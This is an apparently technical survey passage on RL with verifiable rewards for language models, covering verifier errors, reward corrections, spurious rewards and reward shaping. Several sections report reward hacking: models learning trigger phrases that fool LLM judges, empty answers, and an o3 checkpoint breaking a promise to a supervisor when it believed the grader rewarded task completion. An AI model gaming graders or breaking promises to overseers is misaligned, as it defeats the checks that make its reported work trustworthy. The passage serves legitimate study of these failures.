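Every objective so far assumes the verifier is correct, but real verifiers make two kinds of mistake. A *false rejection* fails a correct attempt, for example when an answer matcher expects 1/2 and the model writes 0.5. A *false pass* rewards a wrong attempt, such as a program with a bug that none of the tests triggers. A right answer reached through faulty reasoning is a false pass only if the developer meant to reward the reasoning too, which is the standard CoT-Pass@K applies.

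Random checker errors mostly slow training, but errors that the model can learn to trigger can ruin it, even if they are rare at first.

### The algebra of a noisy verifier

Let a be the probability that the verifier rejects a correct attempt, and b the probability that it passes a wrong one. On a problem with a true pass rate of p, the expected reward is

p(1 − a) + (1 − p)b = b + (1 − a − b)p.

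If a and b are constant, the gradient is J∇p, where J = 1 − a − b is Youden's index. When J is positive, the gradient points in the same direction as with a perfect verifier but is shorter. With a = 10% and b = 5%, for example, it keeps 85% of its length. A verifier that tosses a coin has a = b = 0.5, so J and the average update are both zero. If J is negative, training makes the model worse.

On hard problems, a large share of rewarded attempts can be wrong even when the verifier's false-pass rate is low. Suppose a model solves a problem in 1% of its attempts, and the verifier passes every correct attempt and 1% of wrong ones. Out of 10,000 attempts, 100 are correct and 99 of the 9,900 wrong ones also pass, so about half of the rewarded attempts are wrong. If the model solved the problem in 50% of its attempts, only about 1% of the rewarded attempts would be wrong with the same verifier.

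In both cases the expected-accuracy gradient shrinks by only 1%, because the false passes are a random sample of the wrong attempts and don't consistently push the model toward any particular kind of wrong answer. The gradient shrinks more under GRPO, because false passes also increase the standard deviation of the rewards, which GRPO divides by. GRPO's weight on the hard problem falls from 10.1 to 7.1. Individual updates also become less reliable, because when a group has only one pass, that pass is as likely to be wrong as right.

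Dynamic sampling doesn't correct for a checker that passes wrong answers. If the model can't solve a problem at all, every attempt in a group should fail, and the filter should discard the group. But if the checker passes 1% of wrong answers, about 15% of groups of 16 will contain at least one pass. The filter keeps those groups, and every rewarded attempt in them is wrong.

Measurements on programming problems show the same effect. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (Xu, He and colleagues, 2026) graded attempts by Qwen3-4B using only each problem's public tests, then compared those grades with the true results. The tests passed similar shares of wrong programs on two benchmarks, 9% on CodeContests and 12% on TACO. But 21% of the programs that passed were wrong on CodeContests, and 65% on TACO. The difference is mostly because TACO was harder for the model,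 as these figures imply that about 25% of all attempts were correct on CodeContests and 6% on TACO.

### When errors depend on the output

Real error rates aren't constant, because they depend on what the model writes, and training changes that. The gradient of the expected reward then has two more terms:

(1 − a − b)∇p + (1 − p)∇b − p∇a.

The term with ∇b trains the model to write wrong attempts that pass the checker. On a hard problem, 1 − p is close to 1 and ∇p is usually small, so this term can easily dominate the gradient.

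Suppose a language model does the grading and passes every attempt that opens with a certain phrase, as 1% of wrong attempts do before training. A test at that point would find a false-pass rate of 1%, the same as in the random case. But a model that always opens with the phrase gets a perfect reward without solving anything.

The ∇a term pushes the model to avoid false rejections, which is often harmless. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies, describes a model that started answering in Chinese because its verifier rejected answers in English.

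### How often verifiers are wrong

The table's error rates come from Gupta and Joshi for the first three verifiers and from Xu and colleagues for the last two. J is calculated from those rates.

| Verifier and task | Correct attempts rejected | Wrong attempts passed | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer-matching rules, MATH-500 | 10.4% | 0% | 0.90 |
| Language model as verifier, MATH-500 | 16.2% | 33.6% | 0.50 |
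| AceMath-7B reward model, mathematics | 39.2% | 2.0% | 0.59 |
| Public tests, CodeContests | 0% | 8.7% | 0.91 |
| Format and domain checks, ZebraLogic puzzles | 0% | 65.2% | 0.35 |

Answer matchers err mostly by rejecting correct answers. They reject an average of 7% to 14% of correct answers in mathematics and 42% to 65% on general science questions. Much of this comes from how the matchers are configured. Four setups of widely used matchers accepted between 54% and 95% of reference answers rewritten in mathematically identical forms. One setup accepted any answer that was off by one if the reference was 10,000 or more.

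Test suites mostly err by passing incorrect code. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, a program that searched for loopholes found a known-wrong fix that passed the tests for 28.5% of the sampled tasks. But 62% of the tests that a language model wrote to close such loopholes were defective and rejected the correct fix. Whether a verifier tends to accept wrong answers or reject correct ones therefore depends on who wrote the tests as well as on the type of verifier.

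Even a proof checker can reward a proof of the wrong statement. Lean guarantees that a proof establishes the formal statement, but that statement may not express the intended problem. An audit of five formal benchmarks produced 4,833 findings, including statements that were trivially true and others that nobody could prove.

Language models are the easiest verifiers to fool. Single symbols and stock opening phrases such as "Thought Process:" raised the average false-pass rate to 81% for Llama-3-70B and to 6% for OpenAI's o1.

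Nearly all of these rates were measured on a fixed set of attempts, and Gupta and Joshi warn that they can go out of date during training. In one study outside reinforcement learning, a verifier that worked without reference answers caught 68% of the wrong attempts from a weak model but only 17% of those from a strong one. It also rejected 49% of correct attempts on the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% on the easiest quarter.

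### Training with random errors

Models can learn even when many rewards are wrong, if the errors are random. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi cite, researchers inverted the rewards on 40% of the training questions. Qwen2.5-7B still rose from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% with correct rewards. With 50% inverted, J is zero and the model learned nothing, as the algebra predicts.

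The algebra fails to predict other results. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% of the rewards were inverted, although J was still 0.4. Another study inverted individual marks instead of whole questions, and inverting 10% was enough to lower scores by 3 to 5 points. El Mansouri and colleagues reported losses of 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model. They trained for a fixed number of epochs, so slower learning would lead to a lower final score. They also trained without clipping, and restoring it recovered about six points in a short test.

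False passes also seem to do more damage than false rejections at the same J. In code-generation experiments by Rad and colleagues, the final score was 20.8 with correct rewards. At J = 0.3, it was 16.0 when most errors were false rejections and 14.6 when most were false passes. GRPO's division by the standard deviation would produce a gap like this on hard problems. At J = 0.3, GRPO gives a problem with a 10% pass rate a weight of 1.8 if all the errors are false rejections, but 0.7 if they are all false passes.

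### Errors a model can learn to trigger

Egashira and colleagues planted loopholes in the verifier for a set of arithmetic tasks. With a correct verifier, the trained model had a pass@1 of 85.6%. When the verifier also passed wrong answers that contained the word "python", pass@1 fell to 0.6%. With a loophole for answers that began with "Certainly", it was 64.3%. The size of the drop depended on how much extra reward the trigger earned and how often the model wrote it before training. The model did not exploit a loophole that worked only half the time.

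Other teams have seen models find loopholes that nobody planted. Gupta and Joshi describe a run judged by a language model in which 94% of outputs became "Thought Process:". With another judge, 5 of 10 training runs on mathematics collapsed, mostly because the model learned to submit empty answers. On logic puzzles, models listed the expected labels one by one instead of working out the rule behind them, and the verifier's scores kept rising after true performance had stalled.

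Weak tests don't always lead to this. The original tests for MBPP, a set of simple Python problems, passed many programs that a larger test suite rejected. Training with the original tests inflated the reward but left accuracy on other problems unchanged, and false passes did not become more common over 800 steps. This is probably because the bugs the tests missed differed from problem to problem, so the model had no single trick to learn.

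A verifier's measured error rate is therefore weak evidence of whether it is safe to train on. A developer also needs to know whether the false passes share a feature that the model can reproduce, and whether the current model ever produces it.

### Correcting the rewards

If a and b are known, a trainer can replace the reward r with

(r − b) / (1 − a − b).

On average, the corrected reward is 1 for a correct attempt and 0 for a wrong one. The correction also magnifies noise. At J = 0.2, it makes the difference between a pass and a fail five times as large. The trainer has to apply it after GRPO computes the advantages. Shifting or rescaling the rewards leaves those advantages unchanged, so applying the correction earlier has no effect.

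A simpler version corrects only for false rejections. It estimates their rate during training by sending about a tenth of the rejected attempts to a small second verifier. With artificial errors that depended on the answer's format, this version raised the final score from 20.4 to 31.2. With real verifiers, the simpler version and the full correction gained only 1.2 to 2.8 points over the plain rule.

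Neither correction suits errors that match the mistakes the model tends to make. When researchers replaced reference answers with such mistakes, the simpler correction failed even with the true error rates, and only rechecking the labels worked.

Better verifiers help less than their accuracy suggests. TinyV, a 1.5-billion-parameter model that reviews only the attempts a rule-based checker has rejected, added 2.6 to 2.8 points and made each step take 6% longer. xVerify classified answers far more accurately than a standard matcher, but using it as the training reward added only 0.8 points. The small gain would make sense if most of the matcher's errors were false rejections, which mainly slow learning.

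Loopholes are harder to repair. One team trained a judge to reject the trick phrases that models had discovered, which prevented all eight collapses the team had seen earlier. But a new search found phrases that fooled the improved judge 9% to 31% of the time. In Egashira and colleagues' experiments, using a fully reliable verifier on every second step prevented collapse, but the model kept writing the trigger.

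### Spurious Rewards

Shao and colleagues' *Spurious Rewards* (2025) reported a result that seems to contradict the algebra. Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards raised its accuracy on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Rewards for format alone, and even for wrong answers, also improved Qwen's scores. Llama and OLMo models gained little from such rewards or got worse, and Qwen's gains mostly disappeared on AIME 2025.

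A random reward carries no information about correctness, so the improvement must come from something the model already had. Researchers have proposed three explanations.

Shao and colleagues attributed the gains from random rewards to clipping. Random updates up and down should cancel, but clipping removes some of them, and it restrains common tokens less than rare ones. Training can then strengthen the model's existing tendencies. Qwen2.5-Math tends to reason by writing code, which works well on these problems. A later study argues that the bias from clipping is too small to carry a useful signal, and attributes the gains to the strength of the starting model. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) finds that clipped updates with random rewards mainly change the model's entropy. It also notes that Qwen's mathematics models are very sensitive to prompt wording, so studies with different prompts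 start from different baselines.

Contamination is a simpler explanation. Qwen2.5-Math-7B had almost certainly seen many of the MATH-500 problems in pretraining. Given the first 60% of each problem, it could reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that random rewards switch the model from general reasoning to retrieving stored answers. This is consistent with the lack of gains on AIME 2025, which was too recent for the model to have memorised. On an uncontaminated benchmark, only correct rewards produced stable gains.

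The third explanation relies on habits that the prompt brings out. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained versions of OLMo-2 with random rewards. Two versions changed by different amounts even when they trained on identical attempts with identical rewards. The paper also replaced the problems with strings of random tokens. The results differed sharply with and without the usual instruction to solve a mathematics problem, so the instruction alone affected what the model learned.

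These explanations can all be partly true, because memorised answers are one kind of habit and clipping is one way for training to strengthen a habit. The most direct evidence for Qwen on MATH-500 supports contamination, but contamination can't easily explain why an instruction followed by random tokens would matter in OLMo-2.

This has serious consequences for other research, because 44 of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's review that train a model use Qwen. Many of the comparisons between algorithms in earlier sections also use Qwen2.5-Math and test it on MATH-500 or AIME 2024. Random rewards can produce a gain of twenty points on these tests, so a gain of one or two is weak evidence that an algorithm is better. Comparing two algorithms on the same model reduces this problem, but one may score higher only because it is better at bringing out memorised answers. A convincing result needs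 a second model family, problems written after the model's training data was collected, and a run with random rewards for comparison.

### Learning only from failures

Some verifiers are reliable when they reject an answer but not when they accept one. A program that fails a valid test is wrong, but one that passes a few tests may still have bugs. Xu and colleagues call this *one-sided verifiability*. Their method, Negative-Only Policy Optimization (NOPO), lowers the probability of rejected attempts and never directly reinforces accepted ones.

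For each rejected attempt y, NOPO compares the current model with a frozen reference model:

Δ = log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x).

It then minimises

(c/G) × (2/β) × log(1 + e^(βΔ)),

averaged over the group, where c is the number of passes among the G attempts and β controls how sharply the penalty fades. The downward push on a rejected attempt is

(c/G) × 2 / (1 + e^(−βΔ)).

When the two models agree, Δ is zero and the push is c/G. The push weakens as the attempt becomes less likely than under the reference model, so training doesn't keep suppressing an attempt that has already become rare. If every attempt fails, c is zero and the group has no effect. Xu and colleagues chose this because failures alone don't show where the lost probability should go.

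In a group of eight attempts with two passes, NOPO initially gives each rejected attempt a weight of −0.25. This equals the advantage the attempt would get if the trainer subtracted the group mean without dividing by the standard deviation. NOPO therefore starts as ordinary training without the positive updates from passing attempts.

NOPO can give only limited protection, because penalising failures and rewarding passes push the model in the same direction on average, towards whatever the verifier accepts. NOPO doesn't reinforce a particular false pass just because it appeared in a group, but some of the probability it takes from rejected attempts still goes to false passes. If a model always fooled the verifier, none of its attempts would be rejected, so NOPO would have no failures to penalise.

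Xu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B using only public tests and measured its true performance. The table includes Weighted-REINFORCE, which also learns mainly from failures.

| Method | CodeContests pass@1 | Pass@16 | Pass@512 | LiveCodeBench pass@1 | Pass@16 | Pass@512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 25.0 | 41.2 | 51.1 | 26.0 | 34.4 | 42.3 |
| GRPO | 37.2 | 43.8 | 48.5 | 29.4 | 36.2 | 41.7 |
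| Weighted-REINFORCE | 22.4 | 47.6 | 63.6 | 26.2 | 38.5 | 48.6 |
| NOPO | 26.9 | 50.5 | 67.0 | 25.3 | 39.6 | 50.9 |

NOPO has the best coverage by a wide margin, with an unusually large gain of 16 points over the base model at 512 attempts on CodeContests. The advantage carried over to other programming benchmarks. After training on CodeContests, NOPO's pass@16 on CodeForces was 32.1%, compared with 24.6% for GRPO and 22.9% for the base model.

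But GRPO was far better at pass@1 on CodeContests, gaining 12 points even though a fifth of the passes it learned from were wrong at the start. Much of NOPO's advantage at large k may have little to do with verifier errors, since training on failures preserves variety even when the verifier is accurate. Training each method on complete tests as well would separate the two effects.

NOPO also needs a verifier that catches a reasonable share of failures. On OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, the model checked its own answers and caught only 9% to 13% of the wrong ones. OlympiadBench was the only benchmark where GRPO beat NOPO on pass@16, and it did so only with the 8-billion-parameter model (77.0% compared with 76.5%).

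### Models that aim at the grader

A model can also earn its rewards with correct solutions but for the wrong reason. If the verifier is accurate, a model that tries to solve the problem and a model that tries to do whatever the verifier rewards will behave the same way, so their rewards can't be used to tell them apart. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call the second tendency *reward-seeking*. A reward-seeking model represents the process that grades it, and its behaviour depends on what it believes that process rewards.

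Reward hacking differs from reward-seeking because a model can cheat out of habit. For example, it might always skip difficult tests without any notion of a grader. A reward-seeker may behave well as long as it believes the grader rewards good behaviour.

The team, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, measured reward-seeking by changing what a model believed:

1. They generated thousands of fictional documents, such as news articles and internal memos, in which the grader prefers one thing and users or OpenAI's leadership prefer the opposite.
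2. They trained one copy of the model on these documents and a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped.
3. They gave both copies the same tasks and measured how much their behaviour differed.

The grader's preference must conflict with another authority's. Otherwise, a model told that the grader favors a certain coding style might adopt that style because it assumes users like it too.

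To check the method, the team first trained one version of the open model gpt-oss-120b to please users, another to please the grader and a third to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right target each time. A version of gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research had trained to cheat on tests also responded much more to the grader. Its two copies differed by 86 percentage points on average, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. According to the team's shorter account, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a weaker cheating model based on Kimi K2.5 changed far less.

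The main experiment used checkpoints from a reinforcement-learning run of OpenAI's o3 that had no safety training. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, but it couldn't finish the task without that tool. The table shows how often it broke the promise:

| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
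|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

When the choice was between harmless coding styles, the late checkpoints also tended to side with the grader more than the early ones did, while preferences between the other authorities changed little. This is good evidence that something specific to graders grew during the run. The exact percentages are less informative because the documents themselves affected behaviour. At the early checkpoint, both sets of documents made broken promises much rarer than before, perhaps because they mentioned honesty so often.

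The study followed one company's model through one run, so it doesn't establish how common this is, and a first attempt to reproduce the result elsewhere failed. During a course on AI safety, vigji (2026) applied the method to Olmo 3 before and after RLVR and found no such effect (*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*). RLVR therefore doesn't always produce measurable reward-seeking, at least in an open model of that kind.

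#### Why it might spread

Training can make a trait more common without rewarding it directly. Suppose 10% of a model's attempts consider what the grader will check, and these pass 60% of the time, while the others pass 50% of the time. If training made the model imitate only the passing attempts, the share that consider the grader would rise to 11.8%. Each round multiplies the odds that an attempt does this by 1.2, so after twelve rounds about half of all attempts would do it, provided the two pass rates stayed the same.

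The Price equation from evolutionary biology describes how selection changes a trait's average level according to the trait's covariance with reproductive success. In reinforcement learning, reward takes the place of reproductive success. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tested the equation on a small artificial policy trained with GRPO. The reward function did not include the trait, but the trait became more common when it was positively correlated with good actions and rarer when it was negatively correlated.

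In December 2026, van der Weij and colleagues published a more general framework called Trait Selection Decomposition. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) presents it as a way to measure which training pressures make a trait more common, so that developers can change the cause of a bad trait instead of training against its symptoms.

The earlier *Physics of RL* uses a toy mathematical model to explore the hypothesis that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. If the number of updates is fixed, a trick for one type of programming task gets all of them when that is the only environment, but only a hundredth of them when there are a hundred. Working out what the grader rewards can help in every environment, so it keeps gaining from all of the updates, which makes the hypothesis plausible. In the toy model, enough variety let reward-seeking dominate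 even when it was very rare at first.

If the hypothesis is right, it creates a problem for developers, because varied training is also a standard remedy for models that learn narrow tricks. But the hypothesis depends on reward-seeking earning more reward than simply trying to solve the task. Thinking about the grader may add nothing when the verifier is accurate and the instructions are clear, but it gains an advantage from each loophole in the verifier. Researchers could test the hypothesis directly by training copies of the same model on few or many environments, with accurate or faulty verifiers, and comparing how strongly each copy favors what the grader rewards over the intended task.

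## What can be added to a pass/fail reward, and does it help?

A pass/fail verifier gives a nearly correct attempt the same mark as nonsense. The mark also doesn't show where the attempt went wrong or whether the model was uncertain about its answer. Researchers have tried adding each of these kinds of information to the reward. The additions seem to help most where a pass/fail reward gives almost no signal. Some do harm elsewhere, because a model can learn to score well on any added term without solving the problem.

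### Partial credit

The simplest addition is a score for how much of the task an attempt got right. In *Video Models Can Reason with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this on a 5-billion-parameter video model that solves a puzzle by generating a short video of the solution. They trained it on videos of correct solutions, then used GRPO with groups of 16 attempts. A program checked each video against the rules of the puzzle.

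In Maze, the model draws a path from start to goal. In FlowFree, it joins pairs of coloured dots with paths that must not overlap. The partial-credit reward for FlowFree was

0.15 × valid paths + 0.35 × original dots kept + 0.30 × connected colours + 0.20 × grid filled,

where each term runs from 0 to 1. The table gives success rates on 1,000 test puzzles of each kind:

| Puzzle | Before reinforcement learning | Pass/fail reward | Partial credit |
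|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 66.1% | 72.9% | 72.2% |
| FlowFree | 2.4% | 2.5% | 7.9% |

Partial credit made no real difference on Maze, where the results for the two rewards differed by seven puzzles out of 1,000. On FlowFree, it tripled the success rate, while the pass/fail reward produced no improvement in 1,000 steps. Groups in which every attempt fails explain most of this difference, because partial credit lets GRPO rank the failures, whereas a pass/fail reward scores them all the same. At a success rate of 2.4%, about 68% of groups of 16 fail completely if all puzzles are equally hard, and the share is higher if a few easy puzzles account for most of the successes.

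When Zhu and colleagues removed the KL penalty, the model could drift into exploiting the checker by producing visually implausible patterns that satisfied parts of it.

#### Rubrics

When a question has no single correct answer, a *rubric* can replace the puzzle checker. It lists criteria that a response should or shouldn't meet, with points for each. Ahmadi, Masnadi Khiabani and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards*, trained Qwen3-14B this way on questions about heart problems. A response to a question about chest pain might earn two points for advising immediate emergency evaluation and one for mentioning warning signs, and lose two for unsafe instructions about medication. A larger language model, GPT-OSS-120B, checked the response against each criterion separately.

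The training run lasted 1,000 steps, each using one question and six responses to it. The team then calculated the rewards those 6,000 responses would have earned under other rules. Under a pass/fail rule, only 21 would have earned anything. Even a response with 92% of the available points would have received zero. At least 979 of the 1,000 groups would therefore have contained only zero rewards.

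One of the team's own rewards was

15 × share of good points earned − 4.5 × share of bad points incurred,

with a floor of zero and a bonus of 5 for a flawless response. It gave a non-zero reward to 62% of the responses. Training with it raised accuracy on 500 held-out questions from 36.2% to 49.8%, and a second version reached 50.2%.

This is good evidence that a pass/fail reward would have provided too little training signal, but weaker evidence that partial credit caused the gain. The team never trained a model on the pass/fail reward. Two older methods of turning the same kind of rubric into a graded score produced gains of only three and five points, so graded scores alone can't explain a gain of fourteen.

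Ahmadi and colleagues attribute the second version's results to its bonus for questions with long rubrics, but the bonus can't explain them. All six responses in a group share one rubric, so the bonus multiplies their rewards by the same factor, and GRPO's division by the standard deviation removes that factor.

Length may explain part of the difference, because a longer response has more chances to meet a criterion. The two best models took about 10 seconds per response, compared with 5 to 6 for the base model and the two models trained with the older scores. The same judge model scored responses in both training and testing. A clinician among the paper's authors reviewed 56 responses and found 61% acceptable, but rated eight as risking serious or life-threatening harm if someone acted on them. The clinician did not review the base model's responses, so the review can't show whether training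 improved the advice.

### The case for keeping the reward binary

In *Physics-R1*, Yang (2026) argues that models can exploit partial credit more easily than they can earn it. Yang trained Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, a model that reads text and images, on 2,268 physics problems with two rewards. The first gave 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. The second added up to 0.10 for putting an answer in a box, 0.15 for recognisable units and 0.20 for a well-formed fraction. It subtracted 0.25 if the answer violated a conservation law and capped the total at 1.

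Yang illustrates the difference with eight attempts, four correct and four wrong, at a problem whose answer is 19.6 newtons. The advantages below are calculated from Yang's rewards. They differ slightly from the paper's figures because Yang miscalculates the standard deviation.

| Attempt | Pass/fail advantage | Shaped reward | Shaped advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four correct attempts | +1 | 1 | +0.96 |
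| Answer 42.0, with units and a fraction | −1 | 0.45 | −0.45 |
| Answer 42.0, with a fraction | −1 | 0.30 | −0.83 |
| Answer 19.8, with units | −1 | 0.25 | −0.96 |
| No final answer | −1 | 0 | −1.59 |

The answer of 19.8 only just misses the checker's 1% tolerance, yet it is penalized twice as much as a well-presented answer that is off by more than a factor of two. The cap gives all correct attempts the same reward, so the extra terms only rank the wrong ones, and they do so by appearance. Yang found that in 87% of the pairs whose order the extra terms changed, both attempts were wrong.

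Yang also argues that shaping weakens the contrast between correct and incorrect attempts. The extra terms add variation within a group, and dividing by a larger standard deviation gives correct attempts a smaller advantage. This effect is small. By Yang's own approximation, it reduces the advantage by about 3% at a pass rate of 50% and 12% when one attempt in 16 passes.

Groups in which every attempt fails are probably a bigger problem. GRPO rescales even small differences in reward, so a shaped reward produces full-sized updates from these groups, and the model mostly learns presentation from those updates. Discarding groups with no correct answers, as DAPO's filter does, would prevent this.

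The table compares the two rewards after 60 steps, in one run of each:

| Benchmark | Before training | Pass/fail | Shaped |
|---|---|---|---|
| PhysReason | 23.9 | 32.2 | 23.3 |
| PhysUniBench, open-ended | 35.3 | 37.0 | 37.7 |
| OlympiadBench, physics | 39.3 | 45.4 | 40.5 |
| PhysOlym-A | 8.0 | 25.6 | 19.2 |

Yang repeated the pass/fail run with two other random seeds, which gives some idea of the noise. Scores on PhysReason had a standard deviation of 6.4 points between runs, so the largest gap in the table could be mostly luck. On the two olympiad benchmarks, the standard deviations were 1.5 and 1.7 points, well below the gaps of 4.9 and 6.4, so I think the result is real for those two.

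The physics and FlowFree results are compatible. Connecting colours and filling the grid are parts of solving the puzzle, whereas a model can add a fraction and a unit to any wrong answer. The physics model could also already solve many of its training problems, so it needed the extra signal less. Partial credit therefore seems worthwhile when success is rare and an attempt can earn the credit only by getting closer to a solution. Even then, a trainer can switch to pass/fail once full solutions start to appear, as Sun and colleagues did with their factory puzzles.

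### Scoring each step

A *process reward model* scores each step of the reasoning, whereas partial credit gives one score to the whole attempt. *DeepSeekMath* described a version for GRPO in which a token's advantage is the sum of the normalised scores of its own step and all later steps.

Suppose a solution has three sound steps and then an error, with normalised scores of +0.5, +0.5, +0.5 and −1.5. Each step's advantage is the sum of the scores from that step onwards, so the advantages are 0, −0.5, −1 and −1.5. Training therefore penalises the faulty step most and the first step not at all, whereas a single failing mark would have penalised all four equally.

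Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, tested step rewards in an idealised setting, with a single problem from AIME 2025. It asks for the number of integer pairs (x, y), each between −100 and 100, that satisfy

12x² − xy − 6y² = 0.

The left side factors into (3x + 2y)(4x − 3y). The first factor is zero for 67 pairs and the second for 51. Both counts include (0, 0), so the answer is 67 + 51 − 1 = 117. The team identified five such milestones in the reference solution. A language model checked which ones an attempt had reached, and each milestone earned a much larger reward than the one before.

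They trained three versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. One was the ordinary model, one had already learned the correct answer from examples, and one had been through training that suppressed it. The table gives the share of 128 attempts that were correct:

| Starting model | Before | Pass/fail reward | Step rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.9% | 10.2% | 92.2% |
| Taught the answer | 26.6% | 85.9% | 86.7% |
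| Answer suppressed | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The difference is very large for the ordinary model. However, the mathematics result doesn't support Clay and colleagues' conclusion that dense and accurate rewards can teach behaviour that the base model would almost never produce. A model with a 3.9% pass rate has a 99% chance of solving the problem at least once in 128 attempts, so it already had the ability by the standard of coverage. The only model that never produced the answer before training still failed every time afterwards, although its average reward rose to about 0.6 as it relearned the earlier milestones. The experiment also uses the same problem for training and testing, so it doesn't test whether the skill transfers.

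A simpler experiment in the same paper shows a drawback of rewarding near misses. The task was to reproduce a film quotation exactly, and the graded reward was higher when an attempt had fewer wrong letters. This reward raised a 1.7-billion-parameter model's success rate from 0.5% to nearly 50%, compared with 10% for pass/fail. But pass/fail worked better for a version that already knew the quotation fairly well, probably because a nearly perfect copy earned almost the full graded reward.

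Training sets rarely come with milestones for every problem. The DeepSeek team tried process reward models while developing R1 but gave them up. They found it hard to define a step in general reasoning and to tell whether an intermediate step was correct, and they also worried about reward hacking.

### Rewarding honest confidence

A 0/1 reward gives the same score to a lucky guess as to an answer the model worked out. On a question with four options, a model that doesn't know the answer averages 0.25 by guessing and gets 0 by saying so. Training therefore encourages it to answer every question, and doesn't reward it for indicating which answers are guesses.

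Damani and colleagues' *Beyond Binary Rewards* introduced a remedy called RLCR. The model states a confidence c between 0 and 1 along with its answer, and the trainer subtracts a *Brier penalty*, the squared gap between c and the result, where a correct answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. If the answer is correct with probability p, the average penalty is

p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c² = (c − p)² + p(1 − p).

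Only the first term on the right depends on c, and it is smallest when c = p, so the model does best by stating its true chance of being right.

The pass/fail reward has to stay, because with the confidence penalty alone a model could deliberately give a wrong answer, state a confidence of 0 and receive no penalty. With both terms, a model that is correct with probability p and states p as its confidence receives an average reward of p − p(1 − p) = p², so it still gains by being right more often.

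Under GRPO, the Brier penalty can reinforce faulty reasoning. When every answer in a group is wrong but the stated confidences differ, the rewards differ too, so the attempt with the lowest stated confidence gets a positive advantage. That advantage applies to the whole attempt, including its faulty reasoning, unless the trainer restricts it to the tokens that state the confidence.

#### Ranking answers against each other

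Confidence is useful mainly for deciding which answers to accept and which to pass to a person or a stronger model. In *Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning*, Rodriguez and Rohrbach (2026) measure this with *coverage at 5% risk*, the largest share of answers a user can accept, starting with the most confident, if at most 5% of the accepted answers may be wrong. They found that models trained with RLCR mostly output round confidence values such as 0.8 or 0.9, so many answers tie, and a user can't use confidence to pick out the better answers among those tied.

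The Brier penalty gives little reason to be more exact. If the honest figure is 0.94, saying 0.90 costs only 0.04², or 0.0016.

Their method, CARE, rewards each confidence by comparing it with others from the same stage of training:

1. Pool 384 attempts, 32 at each of 12 problems, and sort them by stated confidence.
2. For a chosen error rate, find the threshold τ that accepts the most answers while staying within it.
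3. Reward a correct answer for having a confidence above τ and a wrong answer for having one below it, and penalise the reverse. The size of the reward grows with the distance from τ.
4. Repeat for several error rates.

With τ = 0.5 and squared distances, a correct answer earns +0.04 at a confidence of 0.7 and −0.04 at 0.3. Two other rewards encourage the model to use many different confidence values. CARE also keeps the Brier penalty, though removing it made little difference.

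The table gives averages over three mathematics benchmarks for Qwen2.5-7B. The last column is the average error rate over all possible acceptance thresholds, so lower is better.

| Training | Accuracy | Coverage at 5% risk | Average error of accepted answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass/fail only | 70.3 | 0 | 31.0 |
| RLCR | 73.1 | 0.8 | 19.3 |
| CARE without the threshold reward | 72.4 | 16.3 | 19.3 |
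| CARE | 73.1 | 42.4 | 12.5 |

After pass/fail training alone, the stated confidences were useless for choosing which answers to accept. Using them gave an average error of 31%, about the same as accepting answers at random.

The jump from 0.8% to 42.4% overstates how much better CARE is than RLCR. Suppose a model's highest confidence is 0.9, which it gives to 40% of its answers, and 94% of those answers are correct. Coverage at 5% risk is then zero, because the user must accept all of the tied answers or none, and 6% of them are wrong. Breaking the tie sensibly could raise coverage to nearly 40%, even if the model became only slightly better at separating its correct answers from its wrong ones. The fall in average error from 19.3 to 12.5 is a fairer measure, and still a substantial gain.

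CARE's benefit also varied between models. With the smaller Gemma 4 E2B, coverage on mathematics rose only from 0 to 0.7% at 5% risk, but from 0 to 37.7% at 10% risk. Because CARE rewards the model for spreading out its confidence scores, a score of 0.6 may not mean a 60% chance of being right, so the scores are safer to use as a ranking.

### Comparing solutions when every mark is the same

Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Arena*, send uniform groups to a language-model judge instead of discarding them. The judge compares the solutions in pairs and decides which has the better reasoning. All other groups keep the verifier's marks.

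Comparing every pair in a group of eight attempts takes 28 judgments. Another version needs at most 18, because it compares each new attempt only with the best, worst and median of those already finished. It then fits the Bradley–Terry model, the formula that reward models use for human preferences, to give each attempt a strength score. It rescales the scores so that the weakest attempt gets 0 and the strongest gets 1, and uses them as rewards.

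Zhou and colleagues trained Ministral-3-8B-Instruct for 1,500 steps on science and mathematics problems, with DeepSeekMath-V2 as the judge. The baseline used dynamic sampling. The scores are averages over six benchmarks in mathematics, science and code.

| Reward | Groups sent to the judge | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier only | 0% | 46.3 |
| Judge scores attempts singly | 100% | 47.3 |
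| Judge compares all pairs | 100% | 51.6 |
| Verifier, with single scores for uniform groups | 47% | 51.3 |
| Verifier, with all pairs for uniform groups | 45% | 53.5 |
| Verifier, with the cheaper comparisons | 43% | 53.9 |

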